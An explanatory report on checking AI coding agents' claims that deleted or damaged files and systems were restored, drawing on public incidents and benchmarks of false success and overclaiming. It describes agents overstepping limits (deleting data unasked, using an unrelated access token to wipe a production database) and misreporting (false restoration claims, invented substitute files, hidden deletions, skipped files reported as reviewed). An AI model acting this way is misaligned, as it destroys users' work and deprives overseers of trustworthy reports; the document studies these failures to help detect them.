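# Checking an AI agent's claim that files or systems were restored

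## What it means to say that something was restored

An AI agent is a language model that works in repeated steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. Software developers are the main users so far. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor can work directly on a user's machine with the user's file access, and they sometimes delete or overwrite things that nobody asked them to touch. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their file access, dated February 2024 to March 2026. After such damage, an agent may try to repair it and then tell the user the result.

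A *restoration claim* is an agent's statement that some state is back as it was before a given moment, or that nobody can bring it back. *State* means everything in the files, databases, running programs and outside services that a task can change. A person or a program can check a restoration claim if there is a *baseline*, which is a record of the earlier state made before the damage. Without a baseline, a checker can confirm that a file exists, but not that it matches the original.

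### How an agent comes to write its closing message

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a language model as "a machine for continuing text". Everything the model produces depends on its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time. The model cannot open a file itself. It outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, and a separate program, the *harness*, carries out the request and returns the result as text. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four necessary parts: a loop, an interface to the tools, management of the context window, and controls such as limits and verification. The harness usually also keeps a record of the session. Claude Code, for example, writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

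*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's Codex follows. The harness combines the user's request with its own instructions into a prompt. The model generates a response to that prompt, one small unit of text (a token) at a time. If the response contains a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, which can happen hundreds of times. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

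The model generates a claim like "The files are back" in the same way as all its other text, and nothing in the agent loop makes the harness check the disk before showing it to the user. Suppose the agent's last command copied files from a backup. The standard Unix copy command prints nothing when it succeeds, so the model writes its closing message from the request, its own earlier commands and an empty result. It is likely to write "The files are back" even if the backup was missing some of them. A careful agent would first list the folder or compare it with a baseline, which would give its message some support. The evidence would then be the output of that check, which the user can read without the message.

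In a long session, an agent may lose details it needs to check a restoration. When the context window fills up, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. A list of the files that existed before the damage could be lost the same way. An agent can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window, and Claude Code passes only a summary back. The main agent may then report a restoration without having seen any of the tool output from it.

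In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Among the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, and the researchers classed another 11% as lying. The reports are public complaints, not a sample of ordinary use, so we can't infer from these percentages how often agents misreport. They do suggest that agents usually give false accounts without intending to deceive. One exception appears in a complaint headed *CRITICAL* on Cursor's user forum, where a user described an agent that acknowledged a deletion in its visible reasoning but left it out of its reply. Cursor answered that the wording of a reply comes from the model, not from Cursor.

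Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, writes that a compiler does not assert success when it has failed, whereas an agent can do so "fluently and in detail". Jarmak therefore treats an agent's claim of completion as a signal that there is something to verify, not as the verification itself. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of agents' progress reports, also separates the claim from the check. A program works out the true stage of the task from the recorded state alone, before anyone opens the model's output.

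### An invented example

Later sections return to the following invented case. A project folder holds 1,000 files. Git, a program that records versions of the files it is told to track, tracks 980 of them, all unchanged since the last recorded version. Git ignores another 19, which hold things like local settings and passwords. The last file, which Git also doesn't track, is a database with 1,240 rows in the format of SQLite, a database engine that keeps all its tables in one file. A server holds a copy of the Git history. An agent deletes the folder by mistake, tries to recover it, and then reports that "everything has been restored".

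| Part of the folder | Before the deletion | After the agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| Files that Git tracks | 980 | All 980 are back |
| Files that Git ignores | 19 | 15 are missing; the agent rewrote 4 from guesswork |
| SQLite database | 1,240 rows | An old backup with 1,190 rows |

A user who counts the files finds 985 of 1,000, and 980 of those have the right content. The missing and incorrect files are all outside Git, so `git status` will show nothing wrong.

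### Three standards of restoration

"Restored" can mean that the same bytes are back, that the same logical content is back, or that the system works as it did before.

The byte standard is the strictest of these for a single file, and the simplest to automate. Reproducible Builds, a project that wants anyone to be able to recreate a published program from its source code, uses this standard. Its *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party can produce "bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts". Because the artifacts must be specified, someone has to say in advance which files the comparison covers, and the word "everything" in the invented example doesn't make that clear. A comparison of bytes also leaves out what the system stores alongside a file. For example, a script can be restored byte for byte and still not run because it has lost its permission to execute.

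Requiring identical bytes is often too strict for databases. SQLite's *Documentation Source Text* lists routine operations that can change a database file drastically without changing what it represents, including compacting the file, rebuilding its indexes and copying it with SQLite's own backup function. SQLite therefore supplies a tool, described in *The dbhash.exe Utility Program*, that computes a short fingerprint from the tables' structure and rows but ignores the file's layout, so two files can differ widely on disk and still get the same fingerprint. If the agent in the example had used a backup made a minute before the deletion, the restored file might well have failed a byte comparison even with all 1,240 rows in place. With only 1,190 rows, the file fails both the byte comparison and a comparison of its contents.

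Comparing logical content is difficult because someone has to define it for each kind of data. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines it explicitly for SQLite and Git. The SQLite definition covers the structure and the rows. The Git definition covers the latest version on the branch, the changes waiting to go into the next one, the working files and the markers of an unfinished merge, but excludes Git's internal history of where each branch has pointed. The paper describes byte equality, this Git state and SQLite's logical equality as "different endpoints", so a pass on one does not count as a pass on another.

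People who run systems for an organization judge a restoration by whether the systems work again. *CP-10 System Recovery And Reconstitution*, a control from the US standards agency NIST, describes recovery as restoring the organization's mission and business functions, and reconstitution as returning systems to a fully operational state. Whether a system works is often what a user cares about most, and checking this catches failures that no file comparison would, such as a service that nobody restarted. But a system can work even when data is missing. A program that reads the invented database will start and answer queries whether it has 1,190 rows or 1,240. Tests also cover only what someone thought to check, so a settings file rewritten from guesswork may pass them.

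### The requirements for exact restoration

Some damage is beyond exact repair however careful the agent is. Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible, according to what someone could do about them afterwards. For exact restoration they set three requirements:

1. The prior state is on record in full, in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action.
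2. The actor can already write that state back, without another person's intervention.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of the agent's actions might be a full record, containing every deleted line, yet give the agent no way to write the lines back. In the invented example, the 980 tracked files meet all the requirements if the agent has access to the server and nobody outside relied on the folder while it was gone. The 19 ignored files fail because there is no record of them, and the database fails because its backup only records an earlier state. An agent that knew this could have said before it started that it could not restore "everything".

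The condition about outsiders covers more than what is on the disk. If a web shop shows wrong prices for an hour and an agent then puts the old price file back, the file is identical to the original, but some customers have paid the wrong amount. The remaining option is a *compensating action*, a new action, such as a refund, that offsets an effect which cannot be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi have a separate class, "compensable", for actions after which a known further step reaches an equivalent state at a bounded cost. In their scheme, the remaining difference is accepted by the actor whose authority and means of recovery are under assessment, not by the customer who overpaid. They caution that a refund alone does not show that all the consequences are bounded. They treat disclosure as irreversible, since deleting a message does not make its readers forget it. One could object that this stretches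 the word "restoration" from the file to its consequences. In practice, a checker can use a file comparison to establish whether the file is back, but not whether the harm is undone.

The requirements can be hard to apply. Waghmare and Sufi keep a registry of 536 tools that agents use, with a draft label for each. Sufi reviewed 150 of them with AI assistance, including all 31 that were labelled restorable. Only one of the 31 kept that label, while fifteen became compensable, ten hard to recover and five irreversible. Because one co-author did the review, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, it does not show which labels are right. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might have observed a change and who could perform the recovery, neither of which can be determined from a tool's name.

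### How a restoration claim can be false

A false claim of restoration is a case of *false success*, in which the agent reports that it completed a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. In the simplest case, nothing was restored because the recovery command failed, it ran on the wrong folder, or the agent never issued one. If the session record shows no such command, the report is also an *overclaim*, a report of work that the agent did not do. Old evidence can make a false claim look credible. In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity reported that a batch edit had damaged about 54 files and that the product's undo function did not restore them. The agent had reported a successful build, but the build ran before the files were damaged, so it was not evidence of their condition afterward.

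Partial restoration is harder to notice, because much of what the user looks at is in order. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) documents a clean-up after an agent had installed an unwanted software package. Eighteen hours after the incident, an oversight agent's first pass had four actions marked complete. Only one of them, removing the package, repaired the system; the others concerned the first agent's instructions. The installation had also left 107 directories behind and corrupted an index file, which no longer listed 17 original components. Nobody detected either problem until a full review three days after the incident. Checking only for missing files would not have revealed the directories, because they were additions. Restoring an outdated copy is also partial restoration, since the copy omits whatever changed after it was made, as the 1,190-row database does. One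 report in the collection of Zhong and colleagues describes an agent that deleted a user's uncommitted files and then pulled in old ones as a fake recovery.

An agent can also fill a gap with content of its own. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that was asked to save and analyse a document it could not find. It wrote a text itself, saved it under a plausible file name, analysed it and reported the job as done. The four guessed files in the invented example would come about in the same way, although the paper's task was not a restoration. They are arguably worse than the 15 missing files, because a missing settings file tends to produce an error message, while a system may run for weeks with a wrong value from a guessed one.

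An agent can honestly guess at missing contents if it says which contents it guessed. *Trace2Eval* (2026) presents a method for rebuilding the workspace in which a past agent session took place. In one step, a model writes the contents of files that the session record does not show. The method keeps records that link the recovered portions to evidence from the session and mark the inferred contents as inferred. If the agent in the example had listed its four files as reconstructions, the user would have known which ones to check.

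Restoring files exactly may still do damage if other people have worked on them in the meantime. Returning a file to its state at nine o'clock removes whatever a colleague added at ten, and a check that only compares the file with the nine o'clock version will pass. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), a security study, confirmed byte-identical and functional recovery in its tests and separately recorded the loss of a legitimate later update. Waghmare and Sufi, whose own experiments include this situation, argue that a check should measure both whether the mistake was removed and whether later work survived. In the example, if a colleague had put new files in the old folder's place and the agent had wiped them, "everything has been restored" would be a poor description even if the old folder had been copied back perfectly.

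An agent can also make the opposite error and say that recovery is impossible when it is not. In 2025, an agent of the coding service Replit wrongly told a user that a deleted database could not be rolled back. This error may do more harm than a false "restored", because a user who believes it stops looking while backups expire. An agent usually cannot know that recovery is impossible, since the claim covers every route to recovery, including those its tools do not reach. Among the reports with a known outcome, Zhong and colleagues judged 40% of the losses at least partly permanent, 31% easy to reverse, and 29% reversible with substantial effort. Some routes to recovery lie outside the machine. The AI Incident Database records an allegation from February 2026 that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, deleted a folder with about 15 years of a family's photos. The owner later reported recovering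 them with help from Apple's support staff, using a feature of the iCloud storage service.

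## Reported incidents in which agents misdescribed a recovery

The Replit case of July 2025 is probably the best-known example of an agent wrongly ruling out a recovery. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's agent when the agent deleted the records in the live database. It told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin disproved this by trying the rollback, which worked.

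### Losses that agents called final

In the same month Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost a folder of work to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The agent's command to create a new folder failed, but the agent did not detect the failure and moved Gupta's files as if the folder existed. When asked to undo the move, it looked for the files in the folder that had never been created. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, attempts to reverse the move failed. In its closing message, which a user copied into the forum thread *Another AI fail*, the agent wrote that the files were in "an unknown location" and called the result an "unacceptable, irreversible failure".

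The files had been overwritten, not moved to an unknown location. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6120*, a news article based on Gupta's own post-mortem, explains that the Windows move command can treat a missing destination folder as a new file name. Each file then took that name and replaced the one before it, leaving only the last. The agent was right that most of the data was gone, but it had no good grounds for calling the loss irreversible, because it wrote in the same message that it could not search outside the project folder and so could not rule out that the files were intact elsewhere.

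One commenter in the forum thread doubted the agent's story, arguing that moving files to a missing folder gives an error and deletes nothing. The Unix move command does behave this way when given several files at once. But when given a single file, it renames the file to the missing folder's name, and a second file moved the same way can overwrite the first. The right explanation therefore depends on the exact commands and the system they ran on. Gupta published the session transcript, which is better evidence on this point than the agent's apology.

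*CRITICAL BUG*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, quotes a message from an Antigravity agent that had wiped a user's C: drive. The agent called the damage "irreparable", but it also told the user that the Desktop and Documents folders were very likely in OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage, and that recovery software might find the rest. This advice was mostly sound, but a user who stopped reading at "irreparable" could have missed it. The agent also said the deleted files were "still physically magnetic" on the drive. That can be true of a hard disk, but many computers have solid-state drives, which often discard deleted data soon after the deletion.

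### How the PocketOS database came back

On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. ETC Maryland, a hosting company, has reposted the full account by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds.

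Accounts differ on what happened to the data. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that PocketOS had restored from its newest recoverable backup, which was three months old. Crane was helping customers rebuild bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway had recovered the database and that the customer was back "with all their data". Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported that the company recovered its data two days later, but also quoted Crane's earlier statement that three months of reservations "are gone".

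These accounts describe different moments. PocketOS first went back to the old backup as a stopgap, and Railway later recovered the deleted database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Crane passing on the news from Railway's chief executive, and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". The article also mentions that Railway had at first indicated it could not recover the database or any backups. The statements that the data was gone are therefore out of date.

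Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used. It could have been one of the "disaster backups" that, according to the post, Railway keeps at another site for every customer. It could also have been an ordinary backup, since the post explains that the deletion only made these look unavailable in the dashboard. Abdelwahab gives no comparison with a baseline, such as a row count, so the only support for the word "all" is Railway's statement and Crane's apparent acceptance of it. The post also does not cover what PocketOS did with the data its customers had entered into the three-month-old copy in the meantime.

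The agent contributed little to the mistaken belief that the data was lost. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent described such a deletion as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". This was a general remark in an apology, and nobody had asked the agent whether this database could be recovered. Crane had better reasons to believe the data was lost, including Railway's documentation, which warns that "Wiping a volume deletes all of its backups". A careful agent that read the documentation would have reached the same wrong conclusion, because only Railway's staff could use the recovery method that worked.

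Because the stopgap restored only part of the data, customers who had signed up in the previous three months had no accounts in the restored database. They still existed in Stripe, the payment service, which went on charging them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. Someone checking only the database would have found a valid, working copy from January. They would have had to compare it with Stripe to find the missing customers.

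In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes the agent's admission, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness", which was accurate about the damage. The files were later recovered through Dropbox, a file-syncing service. The service normally copies a deletion to every device, so syncing alone is not a backup. Recovery depends on the service keeping deleted files for some time, and an agent working on the local disk usually cannot see whether it does.

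### False reports of success

Reports of the opposite error, in which an agent claims a restoration that did not happen, are mostly less detailed. Several are one-line entries in the list that Zhong and colleagues published with their study. In one, Codex deleted a user's uncommitted files twice and then made up claims about restoring them from Git. A user could have doubted this without checking the disk, because Git stores a file's contents only after someone adds them to it. In the fake recovery with old files mentioned earlier, the agent then deleted everything again.

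Another incident involved Cline, a coding agent whose file-editing tool emptied a file when it could not find the text it was supposed to replace. The tool then falsely reported that it had reverted the change. The error was in the tool's code, so a model that accurately repeated the message would still have misled the user. A status message from the tool that performed a repair therefore does not verify that the file was restored.

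*Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files* reports that Antigravity's undo button failed without an error message after an agent's command emptied the files. The command had opened each file for writing, which erased its contents, before reading the text it was meant to transform. Git restored the files, but not the uncommitted work. Zhong and colleagues list a Codex user whose undo also failed, and a user of the coding agent Windsurf whose revert recovered only 10% of the deleted code.

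Attempts at repair sometimes add to the damage. One entry describes Claude Code deleting a whole repository, including its Git history and at least 76 commits that existed nowhere else, and then silently discarding all the code during the recovery. In another, Gemini CLI overwrote large files with fragments, then made the loss worse with a Git command that was supposed to restore them. Abdelwahab similarly observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. More data may therefore be recoverable just after the first mistake than after the agent's attempted repair. A user who discovers a deletion would often do better to stop the agent than to ask it to fix the problem.

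### The study of 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues took 205 of their reports from GitHub issues, where users publicly report software bugs. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They do not give their search terms.

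The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (in which someone demonstrated a working attack), and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They first labelled 100 reports by hand and defined the categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, which also served as a cross-check on the first 100. The researchers reviewed the agent's output by hand and refined the definitions as they went. They do not report how often the agent's labels matched the human ones.

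The results on impact come from the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row of the table excludes reports where the answer was unknown, so the percentages in different rows are based on different sets of reports.

| Question | Result among reports with a known answer |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote over files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | Outside the project folder in 42% |
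| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing were wrong 68%, apologised 21%, "lies" 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, not fully 40% (only in part 17%, not at all 23%) |

Total losses typically involved personal data without a backup, and partial losses involved work the user had not yet committed to Git. Easy recoveries often took a single Git command. Harder ones included restoring from backups, as one user did after Codex deleted a 2,200-line file as unnecessary.

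The row on reactions is the study's closest measure of false recovery reports, but it also covers other false statements. The examples of lying include a claim that 15 of 15 bugs were fixed, invented test results and made-up recovery steps. Only the last concerns recovery. The researchers did not separately record whether an agent claimed to have restored something, or whether the claim was true. At most 207 reports can have a known reaction, so the 11% represents no more than about two dozen cases, and an unknown share of those involved false claims of restoration.

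Including the exploits probably raises the 68%. In many of them, a security researcher hid instructions in a web page or file, and the agent followed them and sent out a password or key. The agent has no reason to notice harm in these cases, because the attack is designed to look like part of the job. Most of the users who never noticed are also from this group. The paper does not give separate figures for the 158 incidents, which a reader interested in ordinary accidents would want.

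### Selection and one-sided accounts

A single well-documented report can prove that a failure is possible. If it includes the session transcript, as Gupta's does, it can also show how the failure unfolded. But even many reports can't show how often failures happen, because Codex, Claude Code and similar products have millions of users and nobody knows how many of their sessions went well. The higher count for Claude Code than for Cursor (97 against 37) also doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous. It may have more users, or users who are more likely to post their problems on GitHub, where most of the reports come from. Researchers who log ordinary sessions can better estimate how often agents misreport.

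Public complaints are also likely to underrepresent the most worrying error, a false claim that data was restored. Users can report the opposite error once they recover everything after being told that recovery is impossible, as Lemkin did. But users who believe a false claim of success have nothing to report until they notice a missing file, perhaps months later, when the session may be gone. Public complaints probably overrepresent permanent losses, because few people write a post about a deletion that one command reversed.

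Some reports may not be independent of each other. Zhong and colleagues list five Copilot issues numbered between 14016 and 14021, all about erased code. They were probably filed close together and could come from one angry user or one faulty release. Two other entries describe Antigravity wiping a D: drive with the same command, and they look like accounts of one event even though duplicates were removed. Repeated cases matter little for a list of ways in which things go wrong, but a few of them can change a row's percentage by several points when the row has fewer than 207 reports.

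Most of the reports give only the user's side, and a user can be right about the damage but wrong about its cause. Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, relayed a complaint that Claude Code was erasing a user's uncommitted changes every ten minutes. Bob called the evidence "thorough". The user had found more than 95 entries at exact ten-minute intervals in Git's record, had reproduced the erasure live, and had looked for other programs touching the folder and found only Claude Code. This was strong evidence that resets were happening, but much weaker evidence of what was causing them. The cause was a tool that the user had written and left running for a test, which reset the folder on a timer. One commenter pointed out that the user could have turned Claude Code off for ten minutes to see whether the resets stopped.

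The companies that make the agents have records that could settle some of these disputes, but their accounts are also one-sided. For example, Railway's post about PocketOS largely describes Railway's own safety features. Zhong and colleagues have an interest of their own, since they use the reports to argue for YoloFS, a filesystem they built to hold an agent's changes for review. But they link to the source of every report, so anyone can check a label against the original complaint.

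Their label "lies" needs the most care. In ordinary use, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and a bug report rarely contains evidence of what a model represented as true. A reader can establish that the statement was false, and sometimes that the session already contained evidence against it. The researchers cite the agent that erased a file and wrote "No problems occurred" as an example of an agent blind to what it had done, but they might have classified the same statement as a lie if the agent had also made up a test result.

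"Made a false statement" would be a safer label than one that implies intent, with a note on whether the agent had seen contrary evidence. An agent that writes "restored from Git" after reading a Git error message has ignored evidence, while one that writes it after a command that printed nothing has only failed to check. Showing intent would require stronger evidence, such as the visible reasoning that acknowledged a deletion in the complaint on Cursor's forum. Even there, the user had only the text of the reasoning, which the model also generated.

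## Benchmarks that compare what agents say with what they did

The benchmarks in this section measure how often agents wrongly claim success, or claim work they did not do, in tasks such as changing a flight booking or reviewing code. Researchers give every agent the same tasks and record every result, so they can calculate rates that public complaints cannot provide. None of the tasks requires an agent to restore anything, but the rates are still relevant because a restoration claim is one kind of success report. OpenAI's tests of whether its models can revert changes, covered in a later section, are closer to restoration.

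### How a program checks the final state

*τ²-Bench* (2025) introduced tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent being tested answers and can change records in a database. Each task comes with a list of the actions a correct agent would take. According to *UniACE* (2026), a framework that includes the benchmark, a program replays those actions to build the correct final database and compares it with the agent's final database. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) adds that the two must match strictly.

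Suppose a customer wants to cancel an order and get the money back on a gift card. In the correct final database, the order is cancelled and the card has a higher balance. If the agent writes "Your refund is on its way" but never changes the records, its final database doesn't match the correct one and the run fails. The agent's message doesn't affect this comparison.

Strict matching is fair only if a task has a single correct outcome. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the original tau-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks were written to meet this condition. Byte-for-byte restoration also meets it, because the only correct final state is the baseline. However, tau2-bench comes with the correct state, while a user has a baseline only if someone saved one before the damage.

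AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and music, checks the state with tests instead. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes these tests as small programs that examine what changed in the apps' data. For example, a test might check for a payment of the right amount to the right person. Unlike a strict comparison, tests can accept several correct outcomes, but they only detect errors that someone wrote a test for.

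A state check can also be wrong if the expected outcome of a task is wrong. An agent that does the task properly will then fail the check, and its truthful report will look false. *ReIn* (2026), which reused tau-bench for experiments on recovering from errors in conversation, first filtered out what it calls noisy annotations.

An agent may break rules on the way to a correct final state. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks, in 27% to 78% of the runs that tau-bench had counted as successes. An agent could likewise restore every file correctly by using an access token without permission, and comparing the files with a baseline would not reveal this.

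### False success on tau2-bench

Advani took 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, from tau2-bench's public leaderboard. For the 1,730 runs that had failed the state check, a program searched the agent's closing message for set phrases. It counted phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferred to a human" as an admission of failure. It counted a message with both kinds of phrase, or neither, as ambiguous.

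| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The percentages are shares of the failed runs. In total, 616 failures (35.6%) were false successes, which is about 6% of all runs. A user who has just read a success message needs to know what share of such messages are false. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, 7% of the 8,762 claims were false. Counting every ambiguous message as a false claim would raise this to 11%.

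The telecom runs lower the average. In airline and retail combined, about 12% of success claims were false under the same assumption. So a success message on tau2-bench was usually true, but agents that failed an airline or retail task claimed success nearly half the time.

Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them. However, the phrase search does not connect a claim to a particular action. If a customer asks for two changes and the agent makes only one, "Your address has been updated" may be true even though the run failed. Similarly, in the invented example, "I restored the 980 tracked files" would be accurate, although "everything has been restored" is false. Advani's 616 cases may therefore include some accurate claims.

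The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The two Anthropic models were at 30% to 35%, and the Gemini models and GLM-5 were at 40% to 50%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out long reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that this reasoning explained why the action should have worked and did not check whether it had.

These shares don't show which models mislead users most often, because they leave out how often each model fails. A model that fails 5% of its tasks and hides 80% of those failures makes a false claim in 4% of runs. A model that fails 30% and hides 20% of those failures makes one in 6% of runs, even though it looks far more honest by Advani's measure.

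Telecom stands out, with only 15 false successes among 442 failures. In these tasks the simulated customer can also use tools, for example to change a phone setting, and can see whether the problem is gone. An agent that wrongly announces a fix is therefore likely to be told so before the conversation ends. Advani suggests that independent verification may reduce false claims, but only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain of this type and differs from the others in more than one way. If the hypothesis is right, agents should make fewer false restoration claims when someone else can check the files during the repair.

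### Older results from AppWorld

Advani repeated the analysis on published AppWorld runs from GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder. These models are well out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The agents' claims are clearer in these runs because an AppWorld agent ends a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a status field. Nobody has to interpret its prose.

Of 1,879 failed AppWorld runs with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". The comparable figure for tau2-bench is 45%, excluding ambiguous messages. But Advani had to select the AppWorld runs heavily. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished. Another 3,120 runs were left out because the agent stopped without writing a status. Since the remaining set contains only failures, it can't show what share of all "success" entries were false.

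In the false successes, the agent typically read data from the apps many times, changed nothing and then reported that the task was done. In the honest failures, agents more often tried the same change two or three times. False claims were more common on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%). For a restoration, the equivalent would be an agent that lists the folder, reads a few files and reports that everything is back without having written anything.

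### Tasks that agents could not complete

The tasks in tau2-bench and AppWorld can be completed, and the agents in Advani's data failed them on their own. But some restorations are impossible from the start because no copy exists. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* comes closer to that situation. The researchers tested 11 models, most of them from 2025, on 200 tasks, 40 of each of five types. Each task contained an obstacle, and the researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether the agent's final answer disclosed the problem.

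| Obstacle | What counted as deceptive | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answering without mentioning it | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file lacks the needed information | Answering without mentioning it | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Using the other file without disclosing it | 54% | 3–90% |
| There is no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72% | 30–98% |
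| The file to download does not exist | Not reporting that it is missing | 61% | 0–83% |

The similar file nearby is like the old database backup in the hypothetical example. In both cases, an agent that cannot get the right version presents a plausible substitute as the original. In the two download tasks, agents also invented a file and passed it off as the real one, in 22% of cases when they had no download tool and in 45% when the file did not exist. The researchers did not count an invented file if the agent gave any hint that it was artificial. GPT-5 often wrote substitute files but consistently labelled them, so it scored 0% on the tasks with a nonexistent file.

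The researchers also varied the instructions for three of the models. Telling the agent not to guess and to report problems cut the rate of deceptive answers from 64% to 25% for one model, from 78% to 30% for another and from 83% to 50% for the third. This is a large improvement for one added instruction, but it leaves far too many false reports to rely on it.

The download tasks normally included a follow-up task, such as analysing the file. When the researchers removed it, the rate of unreported failures fell from 90% to 70% for one model and from 90% to 76% for another, but barely changed for the third. A user who has lost files might therefore get a more honest answer by asking only for the restoration. If asked to "restore the folder and then finish the redesign", the agent may report on the redesign without mentioning that the restoration failed.

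The researchers had made success impossible in every task, so these percentages are much higher than the rate of false reports in ordinary work would be. The study also relies on GPT-5 to judge each answer. This is a smaller problem than usual because the researchers already knew that every task had an obstacle, so GPT-5 mostly had to decide whether the answer mentioned it.

### Reviews that skip files

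Agents also misreport long tasks that they could have finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, in which agents review a set of files. The five scenarios are planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service's security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. Nothing is broken, and all the files fit in the model's context window.

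Smyth and colleagues used the session record to determine which files the agent had read. They identified lines that appear in only one file of the set, and counted a file as read if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools. This rule is generous, since an agent that sees one line of a thousand gets credit for the whole file. A judge model then compared the agent's final reply and report with the list of files it had and had not read.

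The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file completely unread. The agent falsely claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%.

| Model | Runs with unread files | Of these: falsely claimed full coverage | Did not mention the gap | Admitted it |
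|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
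| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim but usually did not mention the files it had skipped. A benchmark that checked only for false statements would have ranked it as the most honest model by a wide margin. Similarly, an agent that reports "I restored the source code" without mentioning the 15 missing settings files has not written anything false, but its user may well conclude that nothing is missing.

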